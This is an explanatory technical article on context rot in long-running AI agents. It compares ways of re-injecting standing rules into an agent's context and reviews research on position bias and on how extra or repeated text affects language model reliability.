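# Context rot and repeated policy text in long-running AI agents

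## How rules reach an agent that works in many steps

Context rot is the decline in a language model's reliability as its input grows, even though the information it needs is still there. It matters most for AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and using each result to decide what to do next. Organisations give agents standing rules meant to hold for the whole session, such as a ban on placing orders above $10,000 without a person's approval. Developers worry that a model will stop following these rules as the session gets longer. A common remedy is re-injection, in which the software adds the rule text to the model's input again, sometimes at every step. This may cause problems of its own, because each copy lengthens the input and appears alongside the user's latest request.

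### What the model receives at each step

A language model has no memory of its previous call, so the agent's software has to send it everything it needs to know with each call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. The software sends descriptions of the available tools, general instructions, details about the working environment and finally the user's request to OpenAI's server, which adds a system message. Most items carry a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give them. The server turns all of this into tokens, the units of text that a model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

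The model then produces tokens that form either an answer to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the request and the result to the earlier text, and calls the model again with all of that text. The loop ends when the model answers. Each call is a step, and everything the model receives for that call is its context.

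Text stays in an agent's context until the software removes it. In Codex, each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and as Bolin points out, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user once. If every step adds about k tokens, the software has sent roughly k·n²/2 tokens in total after n steps, since each call repeats what came before. Providers reduce the computation this requires by caching earlier results, which they can reuse as long as the beginning of the input is identical. The context window limits the total number of input and output tokens. Before a session reaches that limit, the software usually uses compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter summary.

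The model receives the whole context at every step, including any rules in the system prompt, the block of instructions at the top. A rule counts as repeated only when the software inserts its text a second time, so that the context contains two copies.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using illustrative token counts. Before the user types anything, the context holds 7,850 tokens, including 4,200 for the system prompt and 1,800 for the project's own rules. The user's request to fix a login fault adds 45 tokens, and four file reads add 6,900. When the agent reports the fix, the context holds about 19,700 tokens, and the user's next instruction adds 40.

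### How attention divides its weight

Those 40 tokens have to influence what the model does next, and they do so through attention. For each new token, the model computes a score s for every token so far, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted mix of the information at those positions. The weight of token i is

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where the sum runs over the whole context, so that the weights add up to one. *Harness as an Asset* (2026), which proposes a framework for making agents more predictable, concludes from this that safety constraints from early in the context receive less and less weight as it grows. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the phrase "attention budget" for the same idea, and adds that n tokens form n² pairs whose relations the model has to capture, while its training data held more short texts than long ones.

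The arithmetic shows only that the average weight falls as 1/n; a particular token's weight need not fall. Suppose one token of a rule has an exponentiated score of 50 and every other token has 1. The rule token gets 5% of the weight among 950 other tokens, but 0.05% among 99,950. However, scores depend on content, and the weights are calculated from their exponentials, so raising the rule token's raw score by about 4.7 would restore its weight to 5%. Training can teach a model to give relevant text higher scores in this way. A model also runs many attention operations, in parallel and in successive layers, each with its own weights.

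Adding a second copy of the rule token to the shorter context raises the two copies' combined share of the weight to 9.5%, and every other token, including those in the latest request, loses about a twentieth of its weight. Experiments are needed to find out whether a shift like that changes what the model does.

### Four ways to deliver a standing rule

The simplest way to give an agent a rule is to state it once, in or near the system prompt. Claude Code does this with a project's main instruction file. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), the agent loads the file when the session starts, keeps it in context throughout and rereads it after compaction. The guide advises keeping the file under 200 lines, on the grounds that irrelevant lines use up tokens and weaken adherence to the lines that matter.

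Alternatively, the software can add the rule at every step and leave each copy in the history as a retained copy. Claude Code can do this with hooks, small programs that run at set events such as a tool call. According to Anthropic's hooks documentation, text from a hook enters the conversation where the hook fired, and Claude Code saves it in the session transcript. (Anthropic recommends the project file instead for instructions that never change.) A hook that returned 1,800 tokens of policy after every tool call would add 90,000 tokens to the context over 50 calls, nearly half of a 200,000-token window.

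Software can avoid this accumulation by giving the model a transient copy of the rule, which is added to the input of a single call and never saved to the conversation history. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has a plugin that does this. By default, the plugin adds the text only when the user has sent a new message, but the "everyTurn" setting makes it do so before every model call. With the same 1,800 tokens of policy, each call would contain at most one transient copy.

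Finally, rules can arrive in timed reminders, which are added every set number of steps or messages and may stay in the context or be removed later. Similar reminders are triggered by events. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) receives short, single-purpose messages just before decisions it would otherwise tend to get wrong. The paper rejects re-injecting the entire system prompt every few turns as a waste of tokens. *OPRD* (2026), which also covers reminders for coding agents, distinguishes a global reminder that persists from turn-local ones that depend on something observable in the session.

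A made-up session shows where the copies end up. The standing rule is "never edit files in the billing folder". The user asks for a fix to a login fault, and the agent reads a file and runs the tests. The user then writes "change nothing yet, just tell me the cause", a new instruction that should govern the next step. The table lists the context at the fourth step in order, leaving out the model's own messages. "Copy" means that a copy of the billing rule directly follows the item. The timed reminder is added at every third step and stays in the context.

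| Context at the fourth step | Once | Retained copies | Transient copy | Timed reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | rule | rule | rule | rule |
| Request to fix the login fault | – | copy | – | – |
| Contents of the login file | – | copy | – | – |
| Test results | – | copy | – | copy |
| "Change nothing yet, just tell me the cause" | – | copy | copy | – |

With retained copies, the billing rule now appears five times and the fresh instruction once. After ten more steps, the rule would appear fifteen times and the instruction still once. With transient copies, the rule would still appear twice, though the transient copy would again be last in the context, after the fresh instruction. A designer can choose a copy's position separately from its lifetime, so a transient copy could go at the top instead.

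In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that places rules in front of the agent's system prompt before each model call. A component called the governance prompt constructor sends the agent's identity, the workflow and the current circumstances to a rule server, which returns the rules that apply. The agent must check each consequential action against these rules and then proceed, correct itself or hand the decision to a person. The test case is a supermarket supply chain, with rules such as human approval for orders above $10,000 and an extra rule that applies only while a supplier is in trouble.

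This design does not by itself accumulate copies of the policy text. Bandara and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from where the rules are placed, provided the constructor starts from the bare system prompt each time. The new block then replaces the old one, and the history below it stays free of policy text. Rule text could still enter the history, since the agent writes out which rules it consulted before each action, and an implementation might keep those notes in the conversation. Another drawback of the placement is that when the applicable rules change, the beginning of the context changes too, and the provider can no longer reuse its cached computation for what follows. Bandara and colleagues report 38 correct decisions in 40 runs, but they did not run a version that gave the agent its rules only once, so the figure does not measure the effect of repetition.

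*Pillar 3* describes how agentihooks, a coding-agent add-on, issues reminders by reloading the user's rule files every 20 turns and the project instruction file, CLAUDE.md, every 40. It sorts the rule files by priority, strips filler words and cuts whatever exceeds 8,000 characters per reload, or about 2,000 tokens. Because it works through Claude Code's hooks, the copies should stay in the transcript. Over 200 turns, it reloads the rules ten times and the instruction file five times, for a total of up to 30,000 tokens if no compaction intervenes.

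A "turn" here is a message from the user, not a model call. An agent that makes 300 tool calls on a single request therefore gets no reminders from this schedule, though one would expect such a session to need them. agentihooks justifies the reloads by claiming that firm instructions at turn 1 have become "soft suggestions" by turn 80, but offers no measurements to support this.

### The name "context rot"

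The term "context rot" comes from a Hacker News comment that Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted on 18 June 2025. The commenter, Workaccount2, proposed it for the way output quality drops as a context grows, especially when the context fills up with distractions and dead ends, and put the onset at around 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5, Google's model at the time. In July, Hong, Troynikov and Huber used the name in *Context Rot*, which reports their experiments at the database company Chroma on how longer inputs affect 18 models. Anthropic then defined it more narrowly, as a decline in how accurately a model recalls information from its context as the number of tokens rises.

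Other writers soon used "context rot" more broadly. Eleven days after the first post, Willison (2025) applied the term to four failure patterns that the writer Drew Breunig had described: an error gets into the context and later steps build on it; a long history outweighs what the model learned in training; unnecessary material makes an answer worse; and new material contradicts old. *Context Engineering* (2026) calls context rot an "umbrella term". *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) uses it for agents that lose track of earlier steps and of what the user wanted, and *Harness as an Asset* uses it for models that let later business preferences override strict safety requirements.

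*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) departs furthest from the original sense of the term. It uses "rot" to mean a decline in task success as a job requires more dependent steps, and it attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context. Padding the context barely changed the rate of decline, and compressing it made the decline steeper, when it should have helped if length were the cause. Different cases of "context rot" may therefore need opposite remedies. The narrow meaning, a loss of reliability as the input grows even though the needed information is still present, is the useful one for judging how rules reach an agent.

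### Three claims about rules and context

Arguments about re-injection tend to run together three claims that could be true or false independently of one another.

One possibility is that rules lose influence as a session goes on. A rule given at the start would affect the agent's behaviour less at step 80 than at step 2, even though nobody has changed or withdrawn it. In the made-up session, the agent would eventually edit a billing file despite the rule against it. If this is right, it is a reason to remind the model of its rules, but it doesn't settle how often or in what form.

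Another view is that any extra text, whether test logs, unrelated files or policy, makes the model worse at using everything else in the context. On this view, 5,000 tokens of policy do harm in the same way as 5,000 tokens of anything else, and the remedy is a shorter context.

The remaining claim is that duplicate policy text makes an agent less likely to follow fresh instructions in particular. If so, the repeated billing rule would make the agent more likely to start changing the login code after the user has told it to change nothing, and more so than an equal amount of unrelated text would. That would be a reason not to keep the copies even when the window has plenty of room left.

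## What the position of information does to its use

The ways of delivering a rule differ in where they put its text. This difference matters only if a model uses text better in some positions than in others. Researchers have measured the effect of position since 2023, mostly by putting a fact somewhere in a long input and asking the model for it.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) began with a task similar to a search assistant's work. The model receives 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens each, followed by a question that someone typed into Google. Only one passage contains the answer. To make the task hard, the researchers chose the other passages by taking those that a retrieval system ranked most relevant among passages without the answer. They tested 2,655 questions with the answer passage in different positions, and counted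 a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

The table gives each model's accuracy with 20 passages, or roughly 3,000 tokens. For comparison, it also gives accuracy with no passages, when the model had to answer from memory, and with only the passage containing the answer.

| Model | No passages | Answer passage only | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
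| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

Even in 2023, the size and shape of the position effect depended on the model. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the U-shaped curve for which the paper is known. Its accuracy fell by 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, where it scored lower than with no passages at all. The other three models scored at least 7 points higher with the passages than without them, wherever the answer was. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than 5 points across positions, while LongChat-13B did best with the answer at the start and hardly recovered when it was at the end.

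A larger context window made almost no difference when the 20 passages fitted into both windows. GPT-3.5-Turbo and its 16,000-token version scored within 0.3 points of each other at every position. To check whether the models treated the order of search results as a sign of relevance, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models they had done so. The U-shape remained. Replacing the similar distractors with random Wikipedia passages raised accuracy overall, but accuracy still depended on position. GPT-4, tested on a sample of 500 questions, was more accurate than the other models but had the same U-shape.

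The other task uses almost no natural language. The model receives a list of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs made of random identifiers and has to return the value for a given key. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. With 300 pairs, about 15,000 tokens, the accuracy of the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token context window dropped to 45.6% at its worst position.

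In both tasks the question came after the data. Each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so the models could not use the question while processing the passages or pairs. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the data. On the list of pairs, this made all models nearly perfect and raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 45.6% to 100%. On the Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose slightly when the answer was in the first passage and fell slightly when it was elsewhere. Stating the question early seems to help a model look up an exact match, but not choose among passages that all look relevant.

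### Harder tests and a different curve

Later tests made the search harder. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find one sentence in a long unrelated text. They added needles that differ only in their label, chains of variables that the model must trace back to a value, and lists in which it must find the most common words. They tested 17 models on 13 tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all the models found the plain needle almost every time, but nearly all got much worse on the harder tasks as the input grew. All supposedly handled at least 32,000 tokens, but at that length only half still beat the paper's threshold, the score of Llama-2-7B (a small 2023 model) at 4,000 tokens. These scores are averages over tasks, so they reflect length and difficulty more than position.

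NoLiMa, a test from 2025, removes the words shared by the question and the needle that make the needle easy to spot. A question might ask who has been to France when the text mentions only that someone lives next to the Eiffel Tower. At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models originally tested scored less than half as high as they had on short texts, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. This test is closer to what an agent with a rule faces, because an action rarely repeats the wording of the rule that forbids it. The rule "never edit files in the billing folder" shares no words with a command that runs a script, even if the script rewrites invoices in that folder.

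In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) evaluated 59 models on seven kinds of task, most of them taken from real uses such as summarising legal documents. In the question-answering tasks, they placed the answer passage at six evenly spaced positions, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Models favoured recent text, as in 2023, but they often used text in the middle better than text at the start. The weakness at the start is the more worrying result for a rule that the software states only once, because that rule appears only there.

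*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that some models are biased towards the start of the input and others towards the end, and that the bias changes with length and task. It also cites experiments with realistic search results in which the bias nearly vanished, because position affected misleading passages as much as helpful ones.

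### What remains in models of 2026

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct update in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, which repeats the 20-document design with eight models, from a small Qwen3 model to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2, using 500 questions per language and the same five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the smallest Qwen3 model. DeepSeek-V4's gap widened to 6.2 points in Arabic. Most models still did a little better at the ends than in the middle, and the scores of DeepSeek's models varied less by position when they reasoned at length before answering.

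That is a large improvement on GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points, though the comparison somewhat favours the new models because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random, which makes the right document easier to recognise. On the other hand, their measure, the best of five scores minus the worst, exaggerates small effects because it can never be negative. With 500 questions, chance alone would produce a gap of a point or more. Position seems hardly to matter any more when a large model has to find one fact among 20 unrelated documents.

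The results differ when the middle of the context holds a task rather than a fact. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of a context of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. They filled the rest with other maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or prose from Wikipedia and news sites. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition.

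The effect of position depended heavily on the text surrounding the problem. With 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. With the same amount of ordinary prose, it did slightly better in the middle than at the end. Three of the four newest models stayed within 4 points of their end-position score with 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, while the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32. When the surrounding text consisted of unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length. Three of the four had their reasoning mode switched on, so the near-immunity that Li and colleagues found in reasoning models does not extend to unanswered problems.

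Zhang and colleagues also tried two copies of the problem at 8,000 tokens, putting either both in the middle or one in the middle and one at the end. These are the results for the four newest models, with unanswered problems as the surrounding text:

| Model | Once, at the end | Once, in the middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
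| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |

The last two columns both have two copies and differ only in where the second copy is. With only 50 problems per cell, the margin of error is up to 14 points either way, so the 10-point difference for GLM-5.1 could be chance. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a second copy clearly helped more at the end than in the middle. The end copy was less reliable at 64,000 tokens. Four older models lost accuracy at that length with a copy in the middle. When a copy was added at the end, two of them recovered fully or almost fully, and the other two remained 10 and 12 points short.

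These numbers can also be read as a sign that the models solved the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when the problem was at the end. If a context ends with an unanswered question, a model may take that question to be the request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this confusion from a weakness caused by the middle position itself. For agents, the confusion may be the more relevant finding, because a long session contains many earlier requests and the model has to work out which one is current.

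Developers' own reports rarely help here. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. All four included scores for coding and agent tasks, but none included scores for the needle test, RULER or five other families of long-context tests. Neither this study nor Li and colleagues' study covers the strongest models of late 2026. The trend suggests that those models find isolated facts in any position. It is harder to guess whether they also keep track of the right request when similar ones surround it.

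### Why position matters at all

Attention can in principle reach any earlier token equally well, so the bias needs an explanation. Researchers have proposed four causes, which probably act together.

One part of the design that favors early tokens is the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over the tokens available to them, then after one layer the first token's mixture is entirely itself, the second's is half first token, and the third's is one third first token. In the next layer, the third token averages these three mixtures, which raises the first token's share to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%. After another layer it is 79%. Early tokens gain because they also arrive indirectly, through every token that has already drawn on them.

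Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this happens in general in networks made only of attention layers. For any token j after the first, its share after t layers is at most

C · (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The share shrinks towards zero with depth, and everything converges on the first token. Real models do not go that far. Each layer adds its result to what a token already carries instead of replacing it, which preserves more of the later text. The proof shows a pull towards the start, and the pull needs no help from the meaning of the words.

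Positional encoding, the method by which a model represents the order of its tokens, pulls the other way. In one version, the model subtracts an amount m from the attention score for every token of distance, so nearby text gets more weight. Wu and colleagues worked out how this combines with the mask. After t layers, the influence of a token x positions back is proportional, up to constant factors, to

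(t + x choose x) · e^(−xm)

The first factor counts the routes by which information can travel that distance through the layers, and it grows with x. The second is the penalty for distance. Influence peaks at about x = t/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.1, that is 95 tokens back in a network of 10 layers and 380 tokens back in one of 40. Adding layers therefore moves the peak towards the start of the text, and strengthening the penalty moves it towards the end. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, a popular alternative that rotates a token's internal representation by an angle depending on its position, has a similar but much weaker effect. The formula has only one peak, so the mask and the distance penalty explain why position matters but don't fully explain a U-shape.

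Attention sinks could account for part of it. These are tokens at the start of the input that receive a lot of attention even when they mean nothing. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) explains in its review of the field that attention weights have to add up to one, so attention that isn't needed elsewhere goes to these tokens. Wu and colleagues' theory predicts sinks in the places where other researchers had observed them. High attention to the start of the context is therefore not evidence that a model is using the rules written there.

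The remaining possible cause of the U-shape is training data. Wu and colleagues trained tiny networks to find the matching label in a sequence of eight labelled items. No U-shape appeared when the right item was equally likely to be anywhere. It appeared when they trained networks with positional encoding on data in which the right item always came first or last. Ordinary text may well have a similar slant, because writers often put important things in the opening and the conclusion, but the experiment did not test that.

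*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) disputes the role of data. According to its analysis, the U-shape exists in a network with random weights, and the dip in the middle gets deeper relative to the end during the first 100 steps of training. The paper calls the effect a "structural inevitability". That seems too strong for finished models, because a hundred steps is a tiny part of a training run and the paper leaves open whether training designed to remove the dip could succeed. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) has evidence that more training on long texts reduces it. The model it studied, Hunyuan-A13B, at first assigned low probability to the right answer when the relevant sentence was between 30% and 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This weakness shrank substantially as training went on.

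The 2023 results also fit the view that a model's design creates a bias towards certain positions and training affects how much of it remains. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B was biased only towards the end of its input. The 13-billion-parameter version had a U-shaped accuracy curve, with 20 points between its best and worst positions, and further training as a chat assistant halved that gap. Flan-UL2 reads its input in both directions and so has no causal mask there. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those it was trained on, but on longer inputs it too was less accurate when the information was in the middle.

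Attempts to repair the bias are a rough test of these causes. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) found that attention weights follow the same pattern as accuracy when a model looks up one of 50 key-value pairs. If skewed attention is the problem, correcting it should help. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes attention calibration, which moves a meaningless passage through, say, 20 positions, records how much attention it gets in each, and uses the result as a baseline for correcting the attention that real passages receive. But other things besides position also skew attention, and *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* found that removing the effect of position did not make attention a good enough guide to which documents were relevant.

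Changing the positional encoding has mixed results as well. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares several such changes. Its own method raised the average NoLiMa score of Qwen2.5-7B from 28.5% to 46.1%, which suggests the original encoding does hurt performance. With that method, the score still fell from 56.5% at 4,000 tokens to 29.1% at 32,000. An older method, Ms-PoE, raised the same model's NoLiMa average by about 4 points but lowered its score on a question-answering task by about 2 points. These scores are averages by length, so they test the positional explanation only indirectly.

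### Where the copies of a rule stand

In the made-up session, retained copies put the billing rule at both ends of the context, and nothing in the research on position suggests that the model would overlook it. The other copies are in the middle, where they are least useful. A transient copy at the end also puts the rule at both ends, without adding copies in the middle. If the rule appears only once, at the top, a model that behaves like GPT-3.5-Turbo would probably use it, but one that behaves like many of the models in HELMET would be less likely to.

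The user's instruction to change nothing yet is more exposed to the effects of position. When it arrives, it is almost the last thing in the context. Ten steps later, the user has not withdrawn it, but ten tool results follow it and the software has added a new copy of the billing rule at the end. Tool results would push the instruction back even without re-injection, and retained copies push it back further. If each copy were an 1,800-token policy, the copies alone would put nearly 20,000 tokens between the instruction and the end of the context.

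Even one copy of the policy placed after the user's message could matter if the advantage of being near the end of the context covers only a short stretch. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, moving the answer from the twentieth place to the fifteenth put about 700 more tokens after it and lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by almost 8 points. An 1,800-token policy after the user's message would add more distance than that, but a one-line rule would add almost none. The large models that Li and colleagues tested would probably lose little on a task like this. Still, a designer can easily avoid the issue by inserting the copy just before the user's latest message instead of after it.

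This evidence comes from retrieval experiments, and obeying a rule is a different task. In a retrieval test, the question tells the model what to look for. An agent about to edit a file in the billing folder gets no question about that folder, so it has to connect the rule with the action unprompted. Yen and colleagues' results suggest that a model can be good at retrieval and poor at following instructions. Llama-3.1-8B found the needle in a simple retrieval test every time at 128,000 tokens. On a task that required it to answer questions and cite its sources in a set format, its score fell from 36.3 at 8,000 tokens to 2.9 at 128,000, while GPT-4o's score barely changed. The score combines correct answers with correct citations, so the fall is not purely a failure to follow instructions, and Yen and colleagues did not vary the position of the instructions. Still, a flat curve on a fact-finding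 test is weak evidence that a model will follow a rule from any position. Likewise, the U-shaped curve found in 2023 cannot establish that agents break old rules because of their position, and rules may lose force over a conversation for other reasons.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that a model can still be using text in the middle of the context even if that text is hard to use, and that deleting the middle removes any answer it contained. A designer who wants to shorten a session can remove the middle copies of the billing rule at little risk, because the same words appear at the top. But the user's instruction to change nothing appears only once and is also in the middle by then, so deleting it would leave no copy in the context.

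## What extra text and repeated text do

Removing old copies of a rule also shortens the context, which may help even where position no longer matters. If any extra text makes a model less reliable, so will extra copies of a policy. Chroma's July 2025 study was a broad early test of whether extra text reduces reliability, and researchers have since tried to separate the effect of the text's length from that of its subject.

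### Chroma's experiments

Hong and colleagues tried to keep each task equally hard while they made the input longer. They tested 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have superseded all of them, so the study is a better guide to which kinds of text cause trouble than to how much trouble to expect now. Chroma also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells retrieval software, which picks out a few relevant passages so that the model doesn't have to read everything. But the team released its code and data, so others can check the work.

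In most of the experiments, the team hid a needle in a long text, either essays by the investor Paul Graham or scientific papers. They wrote eight needles for each of two questions, some close to the question's wording and some only loosely related. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, a score computed from numerical representations of the two sentences. The scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.83. They tested eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. On short inputs, the models did well even with the loosely related needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the close ones. The needle and question stayed the same as the input grew, so the question's difficulty can't explain the fall. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test, unlike in the lost-in-the-middle experiments.

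Hong and colleagues next tested distractors, which they define as text on the needle's topic that does not answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice the writer had received from a college classmate. One distractor was advice from a professor, and another was advice from the classmate that the writer no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger differences on longer inputs. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. When uncertain, Claude models tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer.

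The team also varied the surrounding text. In the essays, models found a needle about search technology more easily than one about writing, which blended in. In the scientific papers, the needle's topic made almost no difference. Shuffling the sentences had a more consistent effect. Averaged over the experiments, all 18 models did better with shuffled text than with coherent text. Hong and colleagues have no explanation for this result, which is surprising because one would expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Token count alone therefore can't predict how much filler will hurt performance, since two fillers with the same sentences and the same length can have different effects.

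To get closer to real use, the team tested models on 306 questions about past conversations from LongMemEval. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering helped with both versions but did not close the gap. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they declined to answer more often. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates it needed, although the dates were there. The short version also removes distractors and the need to search for the relevant parts, so the comparison measures the full benefit of perfect selection rather than the effect of length alone.

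The last experiment has little to do with repeated policy text, although it sounds the most similar. The models had to copy a sequence of 25 to 10,000 words in which one word repeated throughout, except for a single odd one, such as "apples" among many instances of "apple". All models got worse as the sequence grew. Some kept producing the repeated word until they reached their output limit, and Gemini models began to insert words that were not in the input, typically from 500 to 750 words on. In this task the output grows with the input and the model has to keep count, whereas an agent with 40 copies of a policy in its context does not have to write them out.

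### Length without a search

A model can fail a needle test because it didn't find the needle, or because it found it and used it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems (school maths, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding up three of 50 listed variables) and put filler between the information and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word to check whether it could still find them.

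A model given extra text could usually recite the problem but still got the answer wrong. With about 7,000 tokens of essays as filler, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B lost 8 points on reciting the variable problems and 59 points on solving them, from a baseline of 96%. Replacing the essays with blank space made the drop smaller in most cases, but 30,000 tokens of blank space still lowered scores by at least 7 points on every task. Moving the information to the end, right next to the question, did not remove the effect either.

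Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The only remaining difference from the short problem was that the question was further from the information.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | With 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | With 30,000 masked tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
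| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so these losses cannot come from attention spreading over more text. Du and colleagues link them to training, where some distances between tokens occur much more often than others. If that is right, better training on long inputs should shrink the effect, and the scores of the larger models in the study did change much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths, 1.0 on multiple choice and nothing on the variables task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school maths and lost 3.9 on multiple choice.

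As a remedy, the researchers also had the model recite the relevant information and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt containing only that recitation. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral-7B's score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. The new prompt left out the long text, so the gain doesn't show that adding a copy to a long context would help.

### The same question with newer models

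Extra text has a different effect on models that reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long stretch of Shakespeare in front of 400 olympiad-level maths problems. The table compares results with and without the Shakespeare.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
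| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models reasoned less and scored lower, though Gemini's loss of 2.5 points could be due to chance. The models did not seem confused. In the reasoning the researchers read, the model noted that the Shakespeare was irrelevant and continued with the problem. Checking shrank the most. In a closer analysis of Qwen3-32B on easier problems, the reasoning up to the first candidate answer was 12% shorter with the Shakespeare, and the reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter.

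A further experiment linked this to the context itself. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue for 64 tokens with different amounts of irrelevant text before the problem. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no extra text, 26% with 128 extra tokens, and 46% with 16,000. An agent that checks less might also not check whether its planned action fits the user's latest instruction. If so, irrelevant text could do harm even when the model identifies it as irrelevant. This is a guess, since the experiment involved maths and not instructions.

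*Distractor-Aware Truncation* tested the reverse by cutting long inputs to a quarter of their length, removing only text that the answer did not depend on. On BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts through the text of books, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 27.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 32.5% to 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained less than 2 points. The paper attributes this to both models already being at their ceiling, which fits GPT-5.5 (93.3% on the full text) but not Opus 4.7 (72.5%). On questions that required two facts, Opus 4.7 scored 90% without filler, 40% with 32,000 tokens, and 35% after those inputs were cut to a quarter. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, but they suggest that the first few thousand tokens of filler may cause most of the harm. If so, trimming a long context would help little unless the designer could remove almost all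 of the filler.

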